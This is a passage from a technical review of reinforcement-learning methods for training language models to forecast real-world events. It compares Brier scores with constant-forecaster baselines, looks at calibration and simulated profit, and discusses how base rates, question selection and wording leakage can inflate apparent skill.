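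Both calculations assume that the model can pool a couple of hundred questions of the same kind. The previous section showed that this is easy for the overall "Yes" rate and hard for anything narrow. If luck is the main obstacle, adding questions should help, but studies disagree on whether it does. When Turtel and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 questions to 110,000 in their 2025 experiments, the Brier score only fell from 0.197 to 0.195, a difference that chance could easily produce. The extra questions were machine-generated while the test questions came from Polymarket, and this mismatch may have hidden some benefit. But Chandak and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept improving as they increased the training set towards its full size of about 52,000 questions. That model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so it had more to gain.

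### Better scores on later events

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 3,300 Polymarket questions, all of which resolved after every training question. They got their best results with ReMax, an algorithm related to GRPO.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.214 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.197 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions | 0.195 |
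| Average of seven forecasts after training on 110,000 | 0.193 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.197 |
| Polymarket price | 0.162 |

So a fairly small model matched o1, one of the strongest reasoning models of its day, and closed about 40% of the gap between its original score and the market's. Some of that improvement came from averaging seven forecasts, not from training. In the final version of the paper, which uses 1,265 test questions instead, the averaged forecasts scored 0.190.

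These tests are backtests, and a news search restricted to an earlier date can still return an article that someone updated later. To avoid this, Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, ran a live test, which it describes in *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*. On 25 July 2025 its model, based on Qwen3-32B, forecast 251 open questions, and the company collected the outcomes a month later. The trained model scored 0.199, against 0.253 for the original model and 0.170 for the market. With only 251 questions, the 95% interval of ±0.007 that Turtel and colleagues report for 3,300 questions would grow to about ±0.025. An improvement of 0.054 over the original model is still unlikely to be luck.

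In the January 2026 version of *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues also train Qwen3-32B, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Software wrote the 5,120 training questions from news articles, with prediction dates up to the end of January 2025. On 500 questions dated February 2025 or later, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.248, so smoothing out its random variation would not have produced the gain. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times the size, scored 0.226.

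Qwen3 might have seen some events from February or March in its original training text, since it came out in April 2025 and, as Chandak and colleagues point out, has no published official knowledge cutoff. But before outcome training, the model did hardly better than answering 50% to every question, so it can't have been recalling many of the answers unaided.

These results make it hard to argue that outcome training only teaches a model to memorize. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model relies on base rates, a shortcut that tests on questions from the same source tend to miss.

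### How a constant forecaster would have done

The scores above mean little unless we compare them with the constant forecaster's score, b(1 − b), where b is the share of "Yes" answers. Neither Turtel and colleagues nor Lightning Rod Labs publish b for these four test sets, but we can calculate the share at which a constant forecaster would tie with the trained model.

| Test set | Trained model's Brier score | Share of "Yes" answers | Share at which a constant forecast ties |
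|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 Polymarket questions (Turtel and colleagues) | 0.193 | Unpublished | 26.1% |
| 1,265 Polymarket questions (Turtel and colleagues, final version) | 0.190 | Unpublished | 25.5% |
| 251 live Polymarket questions (Lightning Rod Labs) | 0.199 | Unpublished | 27.4% |
| 500 generated questions (Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label*) | 0.198 | Unpublished | 27.2% |

The trained model beats the constant forecast if the true share is closer to 50% than the figure in the last column, and does worse if the share is further away. (For sets where most answers are "Yes", the same comparison applies to the share of "No" answers.) The known shares for similar test sets fall on both sides. In the scoring-rule experiments described earlier, 28.5% of test questions resolved "Yes". At that rate, the *Future-as-Label* model would have a skill score of 0.03. At 22.6%, the approximate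 share in a Metaculus tournament discussed below, its skill score would be −0.13. A real-money market presumably beats a constant forecast, which would put the share on the 3,300 questions above 20.3%, but the trained model could still be better or worse than the constant forecast.

*Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from Thinking Machines, which rents out fine-tuning tools, does include the comparison. Its questions come from Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark. The 1,024 training questions are about events that closed before 20 October 2025, and the 256 test questions are about events that first appeared in the data on or after that date.

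| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill relative to the training base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.09 |
| Always the training base rate | 0.229 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 0.200 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 0.171 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3, before training | 0.205 | 0.11 |
| GLM-5.3, after training | 0.153 | 0.33 |

Both trained models' forecasts clearly contain information beyond the overall rate, which is better evidence for the trainers' view than any Brier score reported alone. It's less clear what the training added. About a fifth of GLM-5.3's gain came from formatting, because unreadable answers earn nothing and their share fell from 1.4% to almost zero. Among readable answers, roughly half of each model's total improvement came within the first 256 training questions. Such early improvement would be expected if the model were adjusting the overall level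 of its forecasts, though a model that already reads news well might also learn quickly how to use that ability. Later scores changed by 0.02 to 0.04 between successive checks, so the exact size of the final gain is uncertain.

The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% also rose, from 72.9% to 75.3% for Qwen and from 72.5% to 78.3% for GLM. But a model that initially assigns too high a probability to "Yes" can improve this share, as well as its Brier score, just by lowering all its forecasts, because some of the wrong ones will fall below 50%. The rise may therefore not reflect skill, even though it looks more like skill than a lower Brier score does.

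A constant forecast is also a weak baseline for these questions. One Prophet Arena event, a football match between PSG and Real Madrid, yields three questions, one for a win by each side and one for a tie. Only one of them can resolve "Yes", so someone who knows nothing about football could start by giving each a probability of one third. In *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model they trained, Chandak's team notes that 81% of Prophet Arena's questions are about sports. They expect a model trained on these questions to learn rules of thumb for sports instead of a general ability to forecast.

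*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic, describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 generated questions. Each asked whether something would happen by a given date. Mantic's search agents first researched each question and summarized what they found. The model then produced a weighted mixture of scenarios for when the event might happen, and software used that mixture to calculate the probability that it would happen by the given date.

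The test was a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters from the second quarter of 2025. Its scoring is logarithmic, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models in the comparison. Always answering 18.8%, the "Yes" rate from the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. That score implies that about 22.6% of the test questions resolved "Yes" and that the best possible constant forecast would have scored 22.9. The model's score was therefore 20% of the way from the best constant forecast to a perfect score before training, and 30% afterwards.

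No constant forecast could score 45.8, so the trained model must be separating likely events from unlikely ones. But it already did so before training, when it scored 38.6, and some of the 7.2-point gain could have come from lowering forecasts that started too high. One comparison suggests that not all of it did. When the researchers trained the model without Mantic's research or the timeline tools, it gained only 3 points. The overall "Yes" rate is just as easy to learn without research, so a model that learned nothing else should have gained about as much in both cases, provided its forecasts started equally far from the right level. Because the researchers removed both the research and the tools, it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the evidence.

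The dates are also a problem, because the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, a span that includes the tournament and several months after it. A question from autumn 2025, or the news summary attached to it, could easily reveal how something turned out in the spring. The researchers made sure the model hadn't seen the test questions themselves, but they don't mention removing training questions dated during or after the tournament. Unlike the other tests here, this one therefore doesn't show improvement on events later than the training data.

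They also searched for the best combination of five forecasts from several models. The best one used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which suggests that the trained model makes different mistakes from the others. This could be because it has new insight, or because the other models' forecasts were all somewhat too high and it had learned to give lower ones.

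### What better calibration adds

Outcome training has its most consistent success in improving calibration. This is usually measured by expected calibration error, the average absolute gap, across bins of similar forecasts, between the average forecast and the share of "Yes" answers. For Turtel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, the error on the 3,300 questions fell from 0.118 to 0.042 with seven forecasts averaged, equal to the market's and less than half of o1's 0.090. In *Future-as-Label*, the error fell from 0.173 to 0.060, and in the live test from 0.192 to 0.060.

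Better calibration helps anyone who has to act on a forecast, because events that the trained model gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But as the Murphy decomposition showed, a forecaster can become better calibrated without getting better at distinguishing questions that will resolve yes from those that will resolve no.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Shifting all the untrained model's forecasts in each bin by that bin's gap would lower its Brier score by the average squared gap. That reduction is at least the square of the calibration error, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

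| Test set | Fall in Brier score from training | Untrained calibration error | Smallest possible fall from recalibration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 Polymarket questions | 0.021 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| 251 live Polymarket questions | 0.054 | 0.192 | 0.037 |
| 500 generated questions | 0.045 | 0.173 | 0.030 |

In all three cases, recalibrating the untrained model's forecasts, which requires neither reading the questions nor training the model further, would have produced an improvement at least about two thirds as large. This estimate is somewhat too favorable to recalibration, because it fits the correction to the test questions' own outcomes and because small samples inflate the measured error. The trained models may also have improved in other ways, since a model can become better calibrated and better informed at the same time. Still, comparing them with the untrained model is too easy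 a test. A fairer comparison would use the untrained model after recalibrating it on the training questions.

### What simulated profit adds

A market price already reflects base rates and most public news, so making money by trading against it should require something more. Trading profit is therefore potentially the most convincing of these measures.

In the simulation by Turtel and colleagues, the model buys one share of whichever side it thinks the market has underpriced. It pays the market price plus one cent for costs, and the share pays $1 if that side wins. In an earlier version of the paper, the model bet only when it disagreed with the price by more than its own calibration error, and made $127, compared with $92 for o1. In the final version, it made $52 on an outlay of $433 across the 1,265 questions, a return of about 12%. It could profit despite having a worse Brier score than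 the market because profit depends only on whether its disagreements with the price tend to be in the right direction.

Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. The model's bets on those questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model did no better than chance where the market was confident.

This pattern is encouraging because extra insight should help most on close calls. But a constant forecaster, which gives every question the same probability, might have profited there too. Somebody who always says 25% will bet on "No" whenever the price is between 40% and 60%. If questions priced at around 50% resolved "Yes" only 38% of the time, that person would win 62% of those bets without any insight. A simple test would be to run a constant forecaster through the same simulation. The results give some reason to suspect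 it would profit, since every model made money, including the untrained one, even when it had to bet on every question.

Leaked information could also help explain why they all profited. Lightning Rod Labs acknowledges that even a subtle leak distorts comparisons with the market, because the market price dates from before the leaked news. In its live test, where such leaks could not occur, the trained model and OpenAI's o3 were the only language models to make a profit. But the market had a better Brier score than the trained model in every category except sports.

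### Questions with no default answer

Chandak and colleagues take the problem of easy rewards more seriously than most. On a yes-or-no question, they argue, bad reasoning has about a 50% chance of being rewarded. So they wrote questions that call for a name or a place. One asks who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. (It was Yulia Svyrydenko.) The model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right, and another model checks the guess against the true answer. The score is

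2q − q² if the guess is right, and −q² if it is wrong

A model that always states zero confidence scores exactly 0, so 0 serves as something like a constant forecaster's baseline. With this scoring rule as the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a separate reward of 1 for a correct guess cut this to about 4%.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, is Qwen3-8B trained on 52,183 of these questions and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Its main test has 302 questions from May to August 2025, which the team generated from five news outlets that supplied no training questions. The model scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size, and guessed correctly more often than Qwen3-235B. It also beat the original Qwen3-8B in each of the four months.

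In a smaller experiment, the team trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-form questions and tested it on 207 from *The Guardian*. Accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. A model that is right a share a of the time, and states that same probability for every guess, scores a². The untrained model could thus have scored 0.037 by attaching 19.3% to all of its guesses. This would have produced nearly half of the improvement without better guesses or any ability to tell which ones were good. The same rule would give the trained model 0.050, well below its actual score of 0.086. Its confidence must therefore track which guesses are right, although the untrained model may have had some of this ability too, hidden by overconfidence.

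The increase in correct guesses matters because, unlike a better Brier score on yes-or-no questions, it can't come from adjusting probabilities. But it amounts to only about six questions out of 207, which is within the range of chance. Llama-3.1-8B improved far more on the main test, by 25 percentage points, though its starting performance was poor.

A model can't always answer "No" to free-form questions, but it can still use other shortcuts. A question about who will be confirmed as prime minister implies that somebody will be, and the model can often do well by naming the obvious favourite. Over 40% of the draft questions that passed the initial checks offered a cruder shortcut, because their text contained the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting, which they suspect was due to shortcut learning. With the leaked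 answers removed, training with the same reward improved its forecasts. Training on another 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better than training on the 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

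## The case that base rates are part of good forecasting

In psychologists' experiments on human judgement, people often forecast badly because they pay too little attention to base rates, and the usual advice is to look one up first. On this view, using base rates is part of reasoning, and a model that has learned that announced deadlines usually slip has learned something about the world. This conflicts with the approach of both critics and defenders of outcome rewards, who have treated a gain from base rates as something to subtract before looking for skill.

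### Base-rate neglect and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told participants that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 professionals. One group heard that 30 of the 100 were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and the other group heard the reverse. Participants then read a few descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, including one of a man who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They estimated the probability that each person was an engineer.

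Such a description should raise the estimate in both groups, but it shouldn't bring them to the same place. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule says that

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(description | engineer) / P(description | lawyer)

The last factor is the same for everyone, and the starting odds are 30/70 in one group and 70/30 in the other, so the second group's final odds should be about 5.4 times as high. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. The actual averages were about 50% and 55%. When a description contained nothing useful, both groups said 50%, although participants who got no description correctly answered 30% or 70%.

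A language model whose forecasts stay near 50% on a question set where 20% of answers are "Yes" makes much the same mistake. Outcome training that moves its forecasts towards 20% corrects that mistake.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later distinguished the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case, from the outside view, which forecasts from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman had once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum, and every member expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had already known how the other teams had done when he gave his own optimistic estimate.

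A pretrained language model may be in the expert's position. Its training data includes many accounts of late projects, but it may not use that information when someone asks about a particular project. If training on outcomes teaches it to do so, it has learned a skill that forecasters value.

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes people who did unusually well in a long-running forecasting tournament. Kacholia lists their techniques in a University of Georgia thesis. The first is to set an initial probability from long-run frequencies instead of overweighting recent evidence. Another is to update that probability as evidence comes in. For example, to estimate how likely a family is to have a pet, a forecaster would start with the share of households that have one, then adjust for what they know about the family.

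Language models sometimes combine base rates with evidence about the specific case without being prompted to. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system in which a model searches the web in steps and writes down a revised probability at each one. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 0.5 and fell to 0.05 after its first search, noting that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and rose to 0.65. Near the end, it found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images. It reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update and submitted 0.28, and the question resolved "No".

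The model would have scored better by stopping at 0.05, though one outcome can't show that 0.05 was the better forecast. A name change ordered by a president and already shown on Google Maps isn't a typical renaming attempt. The trace shows that this forecast would be hard to separate into base rates and reasoning, because most of the reasoning consisted of finding out which base rate applied.

### Starting from the base rate and stopping there

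A constant forecaster stops at the base rate, which none of this advice recommends. In the conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, the forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance uses only the outside view. The more useful forecaster in effect adjusts from there, giving five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% each.

By the usual measure, the first forecaster's calibration error is exactly 0, while the second's is about 0.01, as large as the base rate. In the meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition, the second forecaster loses 0.0005 on reliability but gains 0.0019 on discrimination. The second forecaster's skill score is therefore 0.14, compared with 0 for the first.

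Even the apparent miscalibration comes mostly from looking at only one conclave. Five forecasts of 10% imply a 50% chance that one of the five will win. In any single conclave, either 20% of the five win or none do, so 10% always looks wrong. If the five front-runners included the winner in half of a long series of conclaves, 10% would be exactly right. The 1% forecaster avoids this problem because every conclave elects exactly one pope.

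Forecasters have less to gain from going beyond the base rate when events are rare. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions where half the answers are "Yes" and 50 about rare events, where 5% are. Someone who forecasts each group's base rate gets an overall Brier score of about 0.149. Predicting the rare events perfectly would lower this only to 0.125. Improving from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even questions, with no improvement on the rare ones, would lower it to about 0.099. So on questions about rare events, a forecaster who knows the frequency already gets nearly all the available reward, and outcome training gives a model little additional reward for using news about them.

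### Which frequency has the model learned?

The outside view requires a reference class, which the forecaster usually has to choose. Metaculus describes two questions on which professional forecasters lost to bots because they relied on the wrong history. The professionals gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, partly because he had attended the previous two. The bots gave 20%, mostly because nobody had reported that he planned to go, and he didn't. On a question about youth unemployment in China, the professionals expected the usual seasonal decline after a sharp rise in July, while the bots correctly allowed for the rise to continue. These two hand-picked questions are weak evidence about who forecasts better, but in both cases the professionals were misled by a frequency taken from real events.

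Another problem is that a model trained on outcomes learns frequencies from events that somebody chose to ask about. For example, it may learn that announced deadlines usually slip. Suppose that organizations announce 1,000 deadlines and meet 90% of the 800 routine ones and 30% of the 200 that are in doubt, or 78% overall. If question writers find the routine ones boring and ask only about the others, a model trained on those questions learns that deadlines slip 70% of the time. That rate is useful for forecasting contested deadlines, but it's badly wrong for a user who asks about an ordinary delivery date, because only 10% of routine deadlines slip.

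The distinction between reference-class frequencies and dataset base rates is less clear in practice than in theory. Training gives the same reward to a model that learns "contested deadlines slip 70% of the time" and one that learns "deadlines slip 70% of the time." The first rule describes the world and should hold for new questions about contested deadlines, whoever writes them, but the second holds only as long as question writers keep choosing the same kind of deadline.

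### Correcting for a prior shift

When only the share of "Yes" answers changes, simple arithmetic can repair the forecasts. Let b be the old share and b′ the new one. Then

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Kahneman and Tversky's participants failed to make this calculation. When the base rate of "Yes" goes from 20% to 50%, its odds go from 0.25 to 1, so correcting a forecast means multiplying its odds by 4. A forecast of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, which become 1, so the corrected forecast is 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.8, and one of 0.05 becomes about 0.17.

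The correction makes a large difference even for a skilled forecaster. The hypothetical forecaster from earlier gave a probability of 0.5 to 20 questions, half of which resolved "Yes", and 0.125 to 80 others, an eighth of which did.

| Forecaster | Brier score at 20% "Yes" | At 50% "Yes", uncorrected | At 50% "Yes", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 or 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.276 | 0.209 |

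Without the correction, the skilled forecaster does worse on the balanced set than someone who always says 0.5. With it, the skilled forecaster does better than that, while the constant forecaster's predictions all become 0.5. A bad score after the base rate changes is therefore weak evidence that a model never learned to tell questions apart, since the model may only be assuming the old base rate.

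The correction assumes that each kind of evidence stays as common as before among questions that resolve "Yes" and among those that resolve "No". That would be true if someone made the balanced set by discarding three quarters of the "No" questions at random, but not if they reversed the wording of every question. Reversal turns 20% "Yes" into 80%, so the formula multiplies the odds by 16 and changes a forecast of 0.05 to 0.46, when the right answer is 0.95. Most real changes fall between these two cases. New question writers prefer different topics and set different deadlines, which changes what a given article implies as well as how often the answer is "Yes".

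The formula also needs b′, which nobody knows for a set of open questions. One can estimate it from earlier questions by the same writers, but a single question from an ordinary user doesn't belong to any set.

### Source base rates in a working system

Murphy's system deliberately uses the source of each question. He tested it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the other half from data series. For generated questions, the system gives the model the rate at which questions of that type have resolved "Yes". The rate is 0% for questions about whether a vaccine for some disease will exist by a date a few weeks or months away, 99% for whether a swimmer will still hold a world record, and 58% for whether a share price will be higher. For market questions, the system gives the model the market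 price.

After the model has answered, a second step adjusts its forecasts using outcomes. In terms of odds, the adjustment is

corrected odds = (forecast odds)ᵃ × B × D

where a and B are the same for all questions and D is specific to the source, such as Polymarket or Yahoo Finance. If a is 1, this has the same form as the prior-shift correction, with a separate multiplier for each source. The fitting procedure penalizes values of D far from 1. A source therefore gets the shared correction unless its own outcomes give good reason to depart from it, and this is what makes the method hierarchical.

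The source-specific part protects extreme forecasts. Suppose the model is overconfident on average, so the best shared value of a is 0.8. That alone would raise a 1% forecast for a new vaccine to about 2.5%, even though the 1% needed no correction. A separate D for the source of the vaccine questions can bring the forecast back down.

Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 50. The table gives his April 2026 results for the generated questions, the only ones for which the system supplies source base rates.

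| Forecaster | No calibration | One correction for all sources | Correction for each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, no base rates supplied | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
| Full system, base rates supplied | 61.9 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| Model without search or tools, no base rates supplied | 59.8 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Model without search or tools, base rates supplied | 51.9 | 52.3 | 56.9 |

Neither use of base rates made a detectable difference to the full system on these questions. Across all 400, with base rates and market prices supplied, the system scored 73.4 without calibration and 73.8 with either kind of calibration, a difference that chance could explain. Murphy attributes this to the system's ability to find more specific information by searching, which makes the source's average redundant.

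In the last row, telling the model the base rates lowered its score by almost eight points. Submitting those base rates as forecasts, without a language model, would have scored 58.3, so the model did worse than the numbers it had been given. Calibrating each source separately recovered only part of the loss. Murphy attributes the drop to base rates that weren't specific to the question and a model with no way to check them. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for the simplest version of the defence, because a forecaster can evidently have a base rate and still not know how to use it, as Kahneman's curriculum expert also found.

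The calibrated scores may also somewhat overstate accuracy. Murphy fitted each correction to the outcomes of the other forecasts in the same two batches of questions, from 26 October and 9 November 2025. In a later version of his paper, he warns that the same underlying question can appear in these batches more than once, with different dates.

The temperature questions ask whether a French weather station will be warmer on some later date than on the day of the forecast. Across all such questions on ForecastBench, 56% resolved "Yes", but the shares in the two batches were 95% and 80%. (The batch figures appear to count only the first resolution date, a week after the forecast.) French stations tend to be warm or cold together, with an average correlation of 0.93, so 20 of these questions provide closer to one independent observation than 20. A correction fitted to them would partly reflect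 the cold weather on 26 October.

For these questions, Murphy's system doesn't use the language model. It takes the station's past records from within ten days either side of the target date and counts how often the temperature was higher than on the forecast day. With about 14 years of records, this gives around 270 comparisons. The method scores 59.1 on the temperature questions, compared with 51.0 for Cassi, one of the leading forecasting systems on the benchmark. It is only a base rate, but it is calculated from weather records rather than from how past questions resolved, so it would work just as well after a warm day in April.

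Historical base rates would not have helped with the share-price questions, of which 20% resolved "Yes" in one batch and 45% in the other. Forecasting the historical 58% on each question would have given Brier scores of about 0.30 and 0.26, both worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

### Do bots that use base rates score higher?

*What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* (2026) compares the scores of bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament with their makers' answers to a survey. One question asked whether the bot explicitly estimated base rates in a rigorous way. Among 41 bots, a "Yes" had almost no correlation with the bot's average score (0.02). If explicit base rates improve forecasts, one might expect a higher correlation.

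With so few bots, though, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.29 to 0.33, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. None of the 33 features analyzed had a statistically significant correlation after correcting for the number of tests, including the use of a frontier model, which Metaculus has found important in several earlier tournaments. The respondents were also an unusual group, since the makers of only 48 of the 180 bots took part and 62% of them had won prize money, which Metaculus required them to complete the survey to receive. Metaculus adds that makers may have misreported what they did, or done it badly.

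There's a more basic problem with using the result to judge base rates. The survey asked about an explicit step, but a good model may consider how often similar events happen without being given one. The score was also relative to other bots, so if nearly every bot already uses base rates in some form, using them brings no advantage, however much it improves the forecasts.

In the previous survey, by contrast, using explicit base rates had a correlation of 0.38 with score among prize winners in the fall 2025 tournament, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). Of the top 15 winners, 40% reported using them, compared with 7% of the bottom half. But Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* had only 29 winners among its respondents, so these percentages correspond to six bots and one bot. Disagreement between two small surveys is about what one would expect whether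 the true effect is modest or zero.

The spring answers hint that how a bot finds its base rate matters. Checking similar questions or prediction markets correlated with score at 0.34, one of the highest correlations in the survey, though it too failed the stricter significance test. Similar questions can supply a reference class, but a similar market may also just supply the crowd's answer. One maker, quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, had combined reference-class base rates with market and community forecasts and found that this consistently mattered more than clever prompting. That advice doesn't separate the effect of base rates from the effect of crowd forecasts either.

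Prompting experiments have been discouraging. According to Murphy's review of earlier work, a 2024 study by Pratt and colleagues found that telling Google's PaLM 2 to use superforecasters' techniques, including base rates, did not improve on a basic prompt. Pratt and colleagues attributed the model's apparent accuracy to a general bias towards "No", which happened to suit a question set with few "Yes" answers. On such questions, a model with this bias can score as well as one that takes the outside view, without using any reference class.

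## How much the wording of a question reveals about its answer

A bias towards "No" helps a model only on questions that mostly resolve "No". More generally, a model can learn a shortcut from its training questions only if their wording carries some information about their answers. It usually does, but how much it reveals, and which answer it favors, depends on who wrote the questions and which ones they kept.

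### Most questions resolve "No", but not in every set

Metaculus's tournament for forecasting bots in the second quarter of 2025 had 348 questions. Roughly 200 were yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus found that 80% of those resolved "No", compared with 70% on its main feed. People tend to ask whether something will change by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that the world mostly changes slowly and has them write down what the outcome would be if nothing changed. Instructions like these can therefore lead a model to expect no change before any training on outcomes.

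Questions from prediction markets can resolve "No" even more often. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the later version of his paper, Murphy finds that only 12% of his 200 ForecastBench market questions resolved "Yes".

Questions about the future written by software show a similar lean toward "No". In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of that year. Of these, 29.1% resolved "Yes" and 70.6% "No", and the few others had no valid answer. The researchers noticed that questions about whether a large institution would, within the next three months, do what it had announced "almost invariably" resolved "No". One example is whether the EU would meet a deadline for putting a policy into effect. They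 attributed this pattern to how slowly such institutions work.

If questions about whether institutions will carry out announced plans within three months usually resolve "No", a model could learn this pattern from the wording alone. The pattern reflects something true about institutions, but it depends on the short deadline. Questions about the same plans might well resolve "Yes" if the deadline were five years away.

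The models that Bosse and colleagues tested had not fully adjusted for the tendency of questions to resolve "No". Even with web research, they gave "Yes" an average probability of between 37% and 42%, which was higher than the share of questions that resolved "Yes". Lowering all of a model's forecasts by that gap would improve its Brier score by roughly the square of the gap, or 0.006 to 0.016.

A model that defaults to "No" would do badly on some question sets. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built two sets of questions for March 2026. Of the 300 questions they took from Polymarket, 22% resolved "Yes", compared with 63% of the 232 they had AI agents write. In their main benchmark, dated 1 July 2026 and also written mostly by agents, 62% resolved "Yes".

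| Question set | Resolved "Yes" | Improvement in Brier score from always saying this share instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions | 12% | 0.144 |
| Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2025 | 20% | 0.090 |
| Polymarket questions, March 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 22% | 0.078 |
| Questions written by agents, autumn 2025 (Bosse and colleagues) | 29% | 0.044 |
| Metaculus main feed | 30% | 0.040 |
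| Mostly written by agents, July 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 62% | 0.014 |
| Written by agents, March 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 63% | 0.017 |

Hindsight doesn't seem to explain the high share of "Yes" answers in the July set, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could see some outcomes while writing the questions. The agents searched the open web for questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather, but used only sources from before the forecast date for politics, technology, finance and economics. About 62% of the questions resolved "Yes" in both groups.

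The way question writers set thresholds is a likelier explanation. A question about a company's earnings uses the midpoint of the company's guidance, and a question about a film's opening weekend uses the opening of the previous film in the series. A fixed rule like this stops the writer from picking a threshold with the answer in mind, but it doesn't put the threshold in the middle of the likely outcomes. If companies give cautious guidance, for example, most will beat the midpoint.

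The technology questions, which often ask whether an announced product will come out as planned, resolved "Yes" 78% of the time. That is nearly the reverse of what Bosse and colleagues found with institutions. There were only 27 technology questions, but the contrast suggests that a rule about announcements has to be narrow to hold outside one question set.

### Questions that exist because of their answers

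Questions that software generates from news articles lean heavily towards "Yes", because articles mostly report things that happened. A newspaper will report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but probably not that schools in Washington are staying open.

The question about a body in a Detroit trash can comes from Daily Oracle, a set that Dai and colleagues generated from daily news. Paleka and colleagues list others from the set that resolved "Yes", including one about whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would expand to several brands and a total of 133,500 cases. They estimate that over 90% of the set's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they admit this is subjective.

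A forecaster who knew nothing about where these questions came from should give them tiny probabilities, because each one requires several unlikely details to come true together. Bayes' rule shows how selection reverses this:

odds of "Yes", given that someone asked = odds of the event × P(asked | it happens) / P(asked | it doesn't happen)

Suppose that the chance of a body turning up on that block in that week is one in a million. Suppose also that a question writer working from the news would ask about one in a hundred such discoveries, but about only one in a billion discoveries that never happened. The question is then ten million times more likely to be asked if a body was found than if it wasn't, so the odds of "Yes" are about 10 to 1, or 91%.

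Outcome training on such a set penalizes good forecasting. A model that forecasts 0.1% based on news from before the event gets a reward of almost −1, the lowest possible, while a model that has learned that oddly precise questions resolve "Yes" gets a reward close to 0. But when an ordinary user asks an oddly precise question about next week, the extra detail should lower the forecast.

Some questions are also missing from training data because of their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But hardly anyone writes articles about a company that no longer exists, so software that generates questions from 2025 news is unlikely to produce this one. Training data built this way would include too few company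 failures.

### Keeping only the questions that have resolved

People who write questions in advance can't reveal the outcome in the wording. But a researcher who later keeps only the resolved questions can still reveal answers, as with the question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. In the formula above, "asked" becomes "kept", and the chance of keeping that question is zero if the answer is "Yes", because it would not have resolved yet.

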